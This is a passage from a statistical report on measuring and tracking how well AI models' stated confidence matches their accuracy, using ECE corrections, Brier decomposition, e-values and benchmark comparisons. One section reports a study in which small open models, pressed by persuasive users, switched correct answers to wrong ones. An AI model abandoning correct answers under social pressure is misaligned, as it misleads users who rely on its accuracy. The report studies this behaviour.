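Subtracting the chance level from Claude's measured ECE gives 0.062, but this can underestimate the true ECE because noise adds less to the ECE when the real gaps are large. Suppose a bin has 30 claims at 80% confidence. If the assistant is calibrated, the expected measured gap is 5.8 points. If only 60% of such claims are true in the long run, the real gap is 20 points and the expected measured gap is 20.1. In that case, noise makes the gap larger about as often as it makes it smaller and rarely changes its direction, so taking the absolute value makes almost no difference. Subtracting 5.8 points would give an estimate of about 14 points, well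 below the real gap of 20.

The right correction for Claude depends on how its errors are spread over the bins. An average measured score of 0.120 would come from a true ECE of about 0.117 if the real gap were the same size in every bin, or about 0.09 if half of the forecasts were in perfectly calibrated bins and the other half had all the error. Both values are well above 0.062.

Squared gaps are easier to correct for sampling noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the expected squared gap in a bin is the real squared gap plus a noise term, which is close to the variance of the hit rate. This term is added in full whether the real gap is large or small, so one can estimate it and subtract it.

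### Luck in the Brier decomposition

The reliability term of the Brier score averages the squared gaps between stated confidence and hit rate, so noise in the hit rates inflates it. Noise usually inflates the resolution term too, because it also moves the hit rates at different confidence levels away from the base rate.

For example, suppose a calibrated assistant makes ten claims at each whole-number confidence level from 66% to 75%. Its true reliability term is zero, and its true resolution is only 0.001 because its confidence barely distinguishes true claims from false ones. With so few claims per level, the hit rates will vary widely by chance. On average, the measured reliability term will be 0.021 and the measured resolution 0.019, so the assistant will wrongly appear both badly calibrated and fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score itself isn't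 biased, because the errors in its terms cancel on average.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed what became the standard correction. It estimates the noise from the observed hit rates:

noise = (1/N) × sum over groups of n × h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

where N is the total number of claims, n the number in a group and h the group's hit rate. Groups with only one claim are left out of the sum. With b for the base rate, the corrected terms are:

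- reliability − noise
- resolution − noise + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)
- uncertainty + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The extra term, b(1 − b)/(N − 1), is needed because the base rate is also estimated from the same sample. The corrections cancel, so the three terms still add up to the same Brier score.

In the twenty-claim record from the earlier sections, 7 of the 10 claims stated at 90% confidence were true, as were 5 of the 10 stated at 60%. The noise for this record is (10 × 0.21/9 + 10 × 0.25/9)/20 = 0.0256. The same calculation for Claude uses the ten bins that Nel reports.

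| Term | Twenty claims | Corrected | Claude, 300 forecasts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0250 | −0.0006 | 0.0197 | 0.0125 |
| Resolution | 0.0100 | −0.0029 | 0.0337 | 0.0273 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2400 | 0.2526 | 0.2407 | 0.2415 |

On the twenty-claim record, both reliability and resolution fall to about zero, so noise alone could explain all of the apparent miscalibration and resolution. This does not show that the assistant is calibrated. The tests in the previous section gave some reason to suspect overconfidence, partly because they calculated the noise from the stated confidences, which imply less noise than the observed hit rates do. Claude's forecasts, by contrast, keep about two-thirds of their reliability term and four-fifths of their resolution.

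The corrected estimates of reliability and resolution can be negative, even though the true values can't. Replacing negative estimates with zero removes these impossible values but brings back some of the upward bias. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be free of bias. They also note that the uncorrected resolution can be too low as well as too high. It is too low when confidence separates true claims from false ones very well, for example in two equal groups with hit rates of 90% and 10%.

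The correction removes the average effect of luck, but not its effect on a particular record. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 records of 250 forecasts each. Without the correction, reliability and resolution were both too high by about 0.003 on average. The correction reduced these errors to about 0.001 or less. But the reliability term varied between records with a standard deviation of 0.012, about four times the original bias, and the correction did not reduce this variation.

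### How many bins?

Using fewer bins lowers the chance-level ECE because each bin then holds more claims. But wide bins can hide real miscalibration, since opposite errors within a bin cancel. More data would not help, because the cancellation is not due to chance. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that an estimate of ECE has to account for this cancellation as well as sampling noise.

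Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, recommends the narrowest bins that still leave a test enough power to detect an error of the size that matters. In one example with 5,000 outcomes, where the calibration error changes direction many times along the scale, Kipnis's formula allows up to 303 bins. With far fewer, the errors cancel within the bins, and with far more, noise hides them. The number of bins allowed grows with the square of the number of outcomes, so a short record supports very few. These figures apply to models that predict a whole distribution, such as the range of tomorrow's possible temperatures, and not directly to claims that are true or false.

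When an assistant reuses a few confidence values, its score can also depend on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) calculated the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with different numbers of bins. The result changed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's confidences were at values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small change in the bin edges could move many answers from one bin to another.

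Giving each common confidence value its own bin removes this instability. The rare values still need pooling, but few claims use them, so they have little effect on the total.

### Better estimates of calibration error

When a record has too many different confidence values to treat separately, one option is to group the claims into bins with equal numbers of claims instead of equal widths, so that no bin is nearly empty. In simulations based on ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins. But they work less well when many claims have the same confidence. If a third of an assistant's claims are at 95%, ten equal-count bins must divide those claims arbitrarily between several bins.

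Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a method that chooses the number of equal-count bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds one at a time until the hit rate falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before that happened. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its measurements of language models. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the method was the least biased for realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, but a debiased estimator that subtracts the noise from the squared gaps did better for perfectly calibrated ones. Users therefore can't be sure which method is best without already knowing how well calibrated the model is.

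Another approach uses separate data to find the errors and to measure them. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates from one part of the data how hit rates depend on confidence, then uses held-out data to measure how much of the error this estimate correctly identified. If an assistant is calibrated, any apparent overconfidence in the first part is due to chance and should not recur in the second, so noise no longer accumulates in the score. A poor first estimate can only lower the result, so the method tends to understate miscalibration when data are scarce. Splitting the data also leaves fewer claims for the measurement itself.

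Smoothed ECE replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby confidences, in which closer claims count more. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes one version as free of settings. It averages the differences between outcome and confidence, using a window whose width equals the resulting calibration error. Smoothing avoids the sudden changes that come from moving a bin edge, but random differences still give a calibrated assistant a score above zero. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, an older smoothing method had the least bias of all the methods for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

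None of these methods can make up for having too few outcomes. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues tested how often two of the estimators detected miscalibration. With fewer than 500 outcomes, the estimators could reliably detect only errors larger than 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 outcomes.

### Intervals and consistency bars

A confidence interval is meant to show how uncertain the ECE is, but the usual method, the bootstrap, can give a misleading one. It resamples the observed claims with replacement to make many new samples, then calculates the ECE of each. These samples keep the noise in the original and add more. If a calibrated assistant gets an ECE of about 0.10 by chance on 100 claims, the bootstrap scores will average about 0.14, and the resulting interval will usually lie well above the true value of zero.

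*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) studied the version of ECE based on squared gaps. It also found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely, especially when the calibration error was small. The paper's interval starts from a debiased estimate and can include zero. It relies on approximations for large samples, so it suits benchmarks better than a personal log.

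Consistency bars show how far each hit rate could stray by chance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram if the assistant were calibrated. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced them for weather forecasts in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The method simulates outcomes on the assumption that the stated probabilities are right, then draws a bar in each bin that covers most of the simulated hit rates. An observed hit rate outside its bar is evidence of miscalibration.

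Claude made 20 KalshiBench forecasts in the top bin, with a mean probability of 94.6%. A 95% consistency bar for that bin runs from 85% to 100%, and only 70% of the events happened. Three other bins also fall outside their bars:

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean probability | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 35.3% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75.1% | 54.2% |
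| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 70.0% |

The other six bins are consistent with perfect calibration, though some have gaps of 10 points or more. The 80–90% bin, for instance, has a 17-point gap but only 16 forecasts.

Each 95% bar applies to a single bin. With ten bins, a calibrated assistant has up to a 40% chance of at least one hit rate falling outside its bar, so one miss is weak evidence of miscalibration. Four misses are much stronger evidence, and they are consistent with the comparison between Claude's ECE and the chance level.

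### Letting the data choose the bins

The CORP reliability diagram avoids the choice of bins by using isotonic regression, a method that fits a curve which may stay flat or rise but never fall. The previous sections described how it merges groups whose hit rates are in the wrong order. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, apply this step to individual forecasts as well. Six claims, sorted by confidence, are enough to show how it works:

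| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first merge | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| After the second merge | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The claim at 80% is false and the one at 70% is true, so the hit rate falls as confidence rises. The method merges these two claims into a group with a hit rate of 50%. That is still lower than the 100% hit rate at 60% confidence, so the method adds the 60% claim to the group, which raises the group's hit rate to 67%. No reversals remain, so the final diagram shows a hit rate of 0% at 50% confidence, 67% from 60% to 80%, and 100% from 90% upwards.

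In simulations, CORP estimated hit rates more accurately than ordinary bins at every sample size the paper tested, except when hit rates barely rose with confidence. In that case, a very small number of bins did slightly better. Anyone who applies CORP to the same record gets the same diagram, so an analyst can't improve the result by choosing convenient bins.

Luck still affects CORP's results. In the example, it estimates a hit rate of 0% at 50% confidence from a single false claim. The six claims have a Brier score of 0.192. Replacing the stated confidences with the fitted hit rates would lower it to 0.111, so the measured calibration error is 0.081. Like ECE, this measure can't be negative, so noise pushes it above zero even for a calibrated assistant. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add consistency bands to the diagram. These are continuous versions of Bröcker and Smith's bars,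 and they also assume independent outcomes.

### A guarantee that takes ten million outcomes

All these methods rely on approximations or on assumptions about how hit rates change with confidence. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on calibration error that holds with a chosen probability for any distribution of confidences and any sample size. The method adds a small random change to each confidence, which guarantees that the hit rate varies smoothly with confidence. It then estimates the calibration error and adds a margin for everything that could make the estimate too low.

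The guarantee requires a very large sample. According to the paper's limitations section, a bound to within about 0.01 takes about ten million outcomes, though its experiments section gives 0.02 for the same number. The margin has to cover even very irregular patterns of error. In the paper's simulations, ordinary ECE did about as well as the guaranteed methods on three of four invented patterns, but it failed completely on the fourth, and more data did not help.

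A user with a personal log rarely needs precision to one percentage point or a guarantee that covers every possible pattern, especially if the assistant reuses a few confidence values. Estimating the hit rate of its "80%" claims to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 independent claims. Estimating it to within one point takes about 6,100.

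## How can calibration be followed over time?

The tests in the earlier sections are designed to be run once, after a number of claims fixed in advance, but few people will wait that long before checking their log. A user who tests after every new outcome and stops at the first "significant" result will wrongly label far more than 5% of calibrated assistants as miscalibrated.

### Testing after every new outcome

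Suppose an assistant is calibrated and a user tests its record at 5% significance after 50 claims. The chance of a false alarm is 5%. If the user also tests after 25 claims, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8%, which is less than double because both tests include the first 25 outcomes. By the normal approximation, the chance is about 14% with five equally spaced tests, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. A user who never stops testing is certain to reject calibration eventually, because random fluctuations, measured in standard deviations, will at some point exceed any fixed limit.

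Looking at the log only after an embarrassing error has the same effect, because the user then tests just when the record looks worst.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to test a year of daily forecasts but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test at that point is invalid because the forecaster chose the sample size after seeing the data. But if the forecaster waits until the end of the year, the bias may reverse in the second half and cancel out, and the test may miss it.

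### An e-value by hand

An e-value avoids this problem. Suppose a user wants to test whether an assistant's 80% claims are true 80% of the time and suspects that only 60% are. The user starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 0.75 for each true claim and doubles it for each false one. If the first five outcomes are true, false, true, false and false, the successive values are 0.75, 1.5, 1.125, 2.25 and 4.5.

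Each factor is the probability of a claim's outcome if the suspicion of overconfidence is right, divided by its probability if the assistant is calibrated. This ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for a true claim and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a false one. The value therefore shows how many times more likely the record is if the assistant is overconfident than if it is calibrated.

If the assistant is calibrated, the expected factor for each claim is

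0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1

The value is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the assistant at fair odds. Some gamblers will get rich by luck, but the average across gamblers stays at £1, and no rule for when to stop betting can raise it.

Suppose the user stops as soon as the value reaches 20. If more than 5% of calibrated assistants ever reached 20, the average final value would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit is known as Ville's inequality. The user can therefore check after every claim and reject calibration at the 5% level the first time the value reaches 20, or at the 1% level the first time it reaches 100.

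If only 60% of the claims are true in the long run, the logarithm of the value grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(0.75) + 0.4 × ln(2) = 0.105 per claim. The logarithm has to reach ln(20), or about 3.0, so the average wait is about 29 claims. Half of such records reach 20 within 23 claims, but about one in ten takes more than 60.

The e-value can be checked at any time, but this flexibility reduces its power. A single test after 36 claims detects this 20-point gap about 80% of the time, whereas the e-value reaches 20 by the 36th claim in 71% of records. But a user whose e-value is still at 8 after 36 claims can keep adding claims, which a user of the single test cannot do.

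### Choosing what to bet on

The factors 0.75 and 2 work well only if the true hit rate is near 60%. At 70%, the value grows so slowly that the wait is usually about 450 claims. At 75%, the value tends to shrink, even though the assistant is still overconfident. It also shrinks if the assistant is underconfident.

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the factors for any stated confidence p and suspected hit rate q:

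- q/p for a true claim
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) for a false claim

For 80% claims and a suspected hit rate of 70%, the factors are 0.875 and 1.5, and the usual wait at a true rate of 70% falls to about 106 claims. The formula also gives a single e-value for a log with several confidence levels. A false claim at 100% confidence makes the e-value infinite, since a calibrated assistant would never make one.

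On the twenty-claim record from the earlier sections, a user who had bet from the start that every hit rate was ten points below the stated confidence would have an e-value of 4.3. The reciprocal of an e-value is a conservative p-value, here 0.23. The two single-look tests gave p-values of 0.087 and 0.034 for the same record, so the evidence for overconfidence looks weaker by the e-value.

The user doesn't have to guess q. It can change from claim to claim, as long as each q depends only on earlier outcomes. One simple choice is the Bayesian estimate (true claims so far + 1)/(claims so far + 2). For n claims at the same confidence level, the e-value is then

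(1/(n + 1)) / (binomial probability of the observed number of true claims)

If 60% of the claims an assistant makes with 80% confidence turn out true, this e-value takes about 45 claims, rather than 29, to reach 20. But given enough claims, it can detect overconfidence or underconfidence of any size.

When q changes with the record, the result can depend on the order of the claims, so rearranging them afterwards can produce false evidence. A dated log prevents this by fixing their order. Henzi and colleagues worked mainly with data that have no natural order. They average the e-value over many orders and estimate q with isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagram. In their simulations, their test had less power than the classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed counts in bins. But the classical test's result can depend heavily on how the bins are chosen.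 For one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, its p-value ranged from 0 to 0.91.

### What e-values revealed about weather forecasts

Arnold and colleagues extend the method to forecasts that give a range of values for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each forecast, they find the percentile of the predicted range where the actual value fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, every percentile is equally likely. The method estimates from past forecasts which percentiles come up too often, and the next factor is above 1 if the new value falls at one of those percentiles.

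They applied this to forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain for 22 German weather stations, made one, two and three days ahead. Each station had almost 1,900 days of forecasts between 2009 and March 2014. They used the first year only to estimate the percentiles.

On the island of Helgoland, the e-value for next-day temperature rose in the first half of each year but not in the second. The forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year. The forecasters had fitted their statistical correction separately for April to September and October to March, and those periods did not match this pattern.

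In Schwerin, the next-day wind forecasts looked well calibrated over the whole period, and the final e-value was close to zero, but it had been above ten million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, and the direction of the bias reversed at about that time, so the errors cancelled in the full record. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the high e-value, even though the case study covers 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time. The probability that a calibrated forecast's e-value ever reaches ten million is at most one in ten million, so the probability of this happening in any of 198 combinations is less than 0.002%.

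The same could happen with an assistant. Suppose 30 of its first 50 claims at 80% are true, and then an update makes all of the next 50 true. The total is 80 out of 100, which looks perfectly calibrated. The e-value with factors 0.75 and 2 would be about 190 after the first 50 claims and 0.0001 after all 100. A falling e-value shows only that the bet no longer fits the results, not that the assistant has become calibrated. A plot of the e-value over time is therefore more informative than its final value.

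### Related outcomes

An assistant's errors often come in groups. If it misreads a contract and then makes five claims about it, all five may be wrong for the same reason. The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of claims, m the number in each group and ρ (rho) the correlation between outcomes in the same group. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Fifty claims in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 count as 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17. With a hit rate of 80%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is then about ±19 percentage points instead of ±11.

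A user rarely knows ρ, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1, which means counting the ten groups instead of the fifty claims.

Related outcomes can also make an e-value unreliable. Suppose five claims at 80% are all true or all false together. A calibrated assistant has a 20% chance that all five are false, and doubling the e-value for each one would raise it from 1 to 32. One mistake would then be enough to reject calibration, so the false alarm rate would be at least 20% instead of 5%.

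The user can fix this by averaging the factors within each group and multiplying only the averages. This works because an average of e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they are related. Five false claims in one group then double the value only once. A group with three true claims and two false ones has a factor of (3 × 0.75 + 2 × 2)/5 = 1.25. The groups still have to be independent of each other.

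### Forecasts whose periods overlap

Forecasts for different dates can be related. Suppose a user asks every Monday for the probability that a share price will be higher in four weeks. Two consecutive forecasts share three weeks of market news, so a crash would make several forecasts wrong at once. This makes calibration harder to test, as Bröcker (2022) explains in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*. If the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, calibration implies that earlier errors do not help predict later ones. With longer lead times, calibration does not imply this, so a test needs further assumptions.

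The user can avoid the overlap by splitting the log into four series, each containing every fourth Monday. Bröcker suggests testing each series separately and correcting for the number of tests, for example by using a significance level of 1.25% for each instead of 5%. The correction is conservative, so the combined test misses some real miscalibration.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, instead use e-values to test their monthly forecasts of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, made 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. For a horizon of h months, they split the record into h series and calculate an e-value for each. They can reject calibration at any time if the average of the highest e-values reached so far in each series exceeds e × ln(h) times the usual threshold, where e is 2.718. At the 5% level,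 that is 75 for h = 4 and 135 for h = 12, compared with 20 when forecasts do not overlap. Splitting the record also makes each series short. The euro area has 175 monthly forecasts, which leaves fewer than 15 in each series at the 12-month horizon.

For one-month forecasts, which do not overlap, the e-values detected errors that a standard single test of the full record missed. One forecasting model for the United States gave ranges that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. Its e-value rose to about 10,000 in the 1990s and then fell, while the single test gave a p-value of 0.97. The same kind of model for the euro area had an e-value near 1 until late 2022, when post-pandemic inflation raised it to about 10 million, while the single test gave a p-value of 0.815.

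The single test sometimes gave stronger evidence of miscalibration. For another model's one-month forecasts for the euro area, the e-value rose to 100 early on and then stayed mostly below 1, but the single test gave a p-value of 0.004. At longer horizons, the single test rejected some forecasts for which the e-values stayed low. Some of those p-values may be too small, though, because the test assumes independent outcomes and these forecasts overlap.

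### When the assistant changes

A long record is useful only if it still describes the assistant in use. A new model version, a new search tool or a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant receives before each conversation) can change how often the claims it states with 80% confidence are true. The provider may make some of these changes without telling users.

The user's questions can change too. The first section described an assistant that was overconfident on law and underconfident on arithmetic. If its user began asking mostly about law, its hit rate would fall even though the assistant had not changed. Separate hit rates for each topic would show what happened.

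There are three common ways to deal with old outcomes. A rolling window keeps only the most recent claims, such as the last 100. Down-weighting keeps them all but gives older ones less weight. A restart discards everything from before a known change. Suppose an assistant has made 200 claims at 80% confidence with a hit rate of 80%, and then a new version makes 50 more. The table shows how far each estimate would typically be from the new version's true hit rate, counting both the influence of old data and random error:

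| Method | Expected estimate if the new rate is 60% | Typical error if the new rate is 60% | Typical error if the new rate is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 76% | 16 points | 5 points |
| Last 100 claims | 70% | 11 points | 5 points |
| Each claim weighted 2% less than the next | 67% | 9 points | 5 points |
| Restart at the new version | 60% | 7 points | 6 points |

After a large change to the assistant, restarting the record works best, and using the whole record is very misleading. After a small change, the old claims still help slightly because they reduce random error by more than they bias the estimate. If the user doesn't know how large the change is, restarting is safer because it is only slightly less accurate after a small change and much more accurate after a large one. But with only ten claims from the new version, the restarted hit rate would have a typical error of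 about 15 percentage points. Rolling windows and down-weighting older claims are more useful when the user doesn't know the date of a change.

An e-value should also restart at each new version. While an assistant is calibrated, the value with factors 0.75 and 2 tends to shrink, and after 80 true claims out of 100 it is 0.0001. If a new version is then right only 60% of the time, the value will take about 116 claims to reach 20, instead of 29 from a fresh start. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Over ten versions, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%, and keeping it below 5% would require a threshold of 200 for each version.

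The user should choose the length of a rolling window before looking at the results, because trying several lengths and reporting the worst result is another form of testing until something looks significant.

### Confidence within one conversation

Stated confidence can also change during a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more confident as they build on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions and then four neutral follow-ups per question, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The questions came from a set of 150 and were split equally among factual, technical and open-ended questions.

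Confidence did not rise significantly in any of the three models, although the paper predicted that it would rise in all of them. From the first turn to the fifth, Claude's mean confidence fell by 3.2 points (p = 0.029), while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1. Confidence in factual answers did not change in any model. Claude's decline came almost entirely from the five open-ended questions, where it averaged 9.4 points. The evidence for that decline is weak, since correcting for testing three models would raise the p-value to about 0.09. It is also unclear how the changes were measured, because calculating a change takes two confidence figures and, according to the paper, the follow-up question that produced them appeared only once per conversation.

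The paper's results on calibration are even less reliable. GPT-5.2's ECE over the five turns was 0.355, 0.196, 0.484, 0.059 and 0.629, and the paper interprets the last value as a sign of worsening calibration. In a control condition, the models answered the same question five times in separate conversations. Nothing carries over between separate conversations, so Gemini could not have learned from the repetition, but the paper describes the fall in its ECE from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second as natural improvement.

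How the open-ended questions were marked may explain these numbers. The paper describes them as having no single correct answer but still scores each answer as right or wrong. If Gemini was nearly 100% confident in every answer, and the ten other answers were marked right and the five open-ended ones wrong, its ECE would be about 5/15, or 0.333. If the marker accepted all 15 answers the next time, the ECE would fall to almost zero even though the model had not changed.

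When users push back, the effect is clearer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models questions from three sets and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. Averaged over the three sets, the ECE of the stated confidences changed as follows:

| Model | First answer | After one persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
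| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The ECE rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more confident. The researchers looked more closely at Llama and found that it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, so its ECE would have risen even if its confidence had stayed the same. The models tested are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants, which may be harder to persuade.

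A third experiment tested whether the length of a conversation is enough to raise confidence. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four open models had to guess a hidden object or city from a series of hints, with 226 objects and 223 cities in total. In some conversations, the researchers replaced the latest hint with an empty exchange, the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." Averaged over the four models and two games, stated confidence fell by about 1 point after an empty exchange and rose by about 2.5 points after a real hint, so length alone did not make the models more confident. They were still badly overconfident. Their stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 90%, but only 13% to 34% of their guesses were right.

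A user who logs confidences from long conversations should note the turn and whether they had already disputed the answer. They should keep first answers in a separate record from answers given under pressure. If the assistant states its confidence in the same claim five times, the user should count only one of those statements, chosen by a rule such as "the first", because all five share a single outcome.

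## Can a short record show which of two assistants is better calibrated?

A short record will reveal only a large difference in calibration between two assistants. A user can detect smaller differences by giving both assistants the same questions and comparing them question by question, because the variation in question difficulty then largely cancels out.

### Comparing question by question

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same six questions. The table gives each assistant's stated confidence, whether its answer was right, and its Brier penalty:

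| Question | A | A's penalty | B | B's penalty | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90%, right | 0.01 | 80%, right | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 90%, right | 0.01 | 90%, right | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 80%, right | 0.04 | 70%, right | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70%, right | 0.09 | 60%, right | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 60%, wrong | 0.36 | 70%, wrong | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 70%, wrong | 0.49 | 80%, wrong | 0.64 | 0.15 |
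| Mean | | 0.167 | | 0.238 | 0.072 |

B's Brier score is worse by 0.072. To judge this difference we need its standard error, which is the standard deviation it would have if we repeated the comparison with many other sets of questions. If A and B had answered different questions, the standard error would depend on s, the standard deviation of each assistant's penalties, and n, the number of questions:

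√(s_A²/n + s_B²/n) = √(0.206²/6 + 0.262²/6) = 0.136

The difference would then be only about half its standard error and could easily be luck. But most of the variation in the penalties comes from questions 5 and 6, which both assistants got wrong. When they share the questions, only the last column matters. With s_d for the standard deviation of the differences,

standard error = s_d/√n = 0.058/√6 = 0.024

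The same difference is now three times its standard error. Six questions are too few for this test to be reliable, but the calculation is the same for six hundred.

Pairing helps less when the assistants fail on different questions. If A is right and B is wrong, both at 90% confidence, that one question contributes a difference of 0.80, more than all six in the table together. In general,

s_d² = s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B

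where r is the correlation between the two assistants' penalties. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2, s_d is 0.28 with no correlation, 0.20 with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.09 with a correlation of 0.9.

Even with shared questions, a short comparison can depend on one outcome. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, whose forecasts Good Judgment sells, and Polymarket is a prediction market, where prices serve as probabilities. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where counting continued. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to 0.004. Much of the remaining lead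 came from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were also more confident in the winning Democrats. One national swing could have decided all three races, so the record contains fewer than 16 independent outcomes.

### Which differences on ConfidenceBench are real?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. There were 50 questions each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known texts, and facts that the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer answered the same questions, with internet access and one minute for each. The table shows five of the models and the volunteer, with the standard deviation across the three runs after each Brier score. The last column is the score each would have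 got by always stating its own accuracy.

| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Base-rate Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
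| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

All three runs used the same 200 questions, so the spread across runs measures only how much a model's answers change from one attempt to the next, not how much its score depends on which questions the benchmark contains. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was right 74.5% of the time in every run, a spread of zero. But on 200 new questions of the same kind, its accuracy would typically differ by about 3 points by chance.

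The sampling error of a Brier score depends on how much the squared errors vary from question to question. If their standard deviation is 0.2, which is plausible for a good model, the standard error over 200 questions is 0.2/√200, or about 0.014. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of error for small open models that imply standard deviations between about 0.15 and 0.42.

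The standard error of the difference between two models' scores would be about 0.020 on separate question sets, or 0.014 on shared questions if the models' penalties have a correlation of 0.5. A difference has to be roughly twice its standard error to be convincing, so differences below about 0.03 are doubtful. The scores of 0.103, 0.103, 0.105 and 0.117 therefore don't establish a ranking. GPT-5's improvement from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting is also too small to confirm from the published scores, though a paired analysis of the individual answers might confirm it.

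The difference between 0.103 and 0.367 is too large to be due to chance. A squared error lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Even if both models had that standard deviation and answered separate question sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.05, less than a fifth of the observed difference. Claude Opus 4.6 is also clearly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.183.

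A lower Brier score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same score, but Gemini got more answers right. If Gemini had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual confidences improved on that by 0.040, while Claude's improved on the equivalent baseline by 0.079. Claude also has the lower ECE, but the difference is small, and chance alone could give a calibrated model an ECE of up to about 0.07 on 200 questions.

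The volunteer had the lowest ECE and improved most on the base rate, by 0.103. But this was one person, and the accuracy figures are inconsistent. The volunteer's accuracies in the four categories were 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which average 66%, not the stated 70.5%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues use random guessing at 25% confidence as a baseline, which scores 0.1875, and five models did worse. This doesn't mean that random guesses would serve a user better. Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.191, is one of the five, but it was right 67% of the time and its score is better than its base rate's. A perfectly calibrated model that was right half the time and always said 50% would score 0.25, also worse than the random guesser.

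### How many questions are enough?

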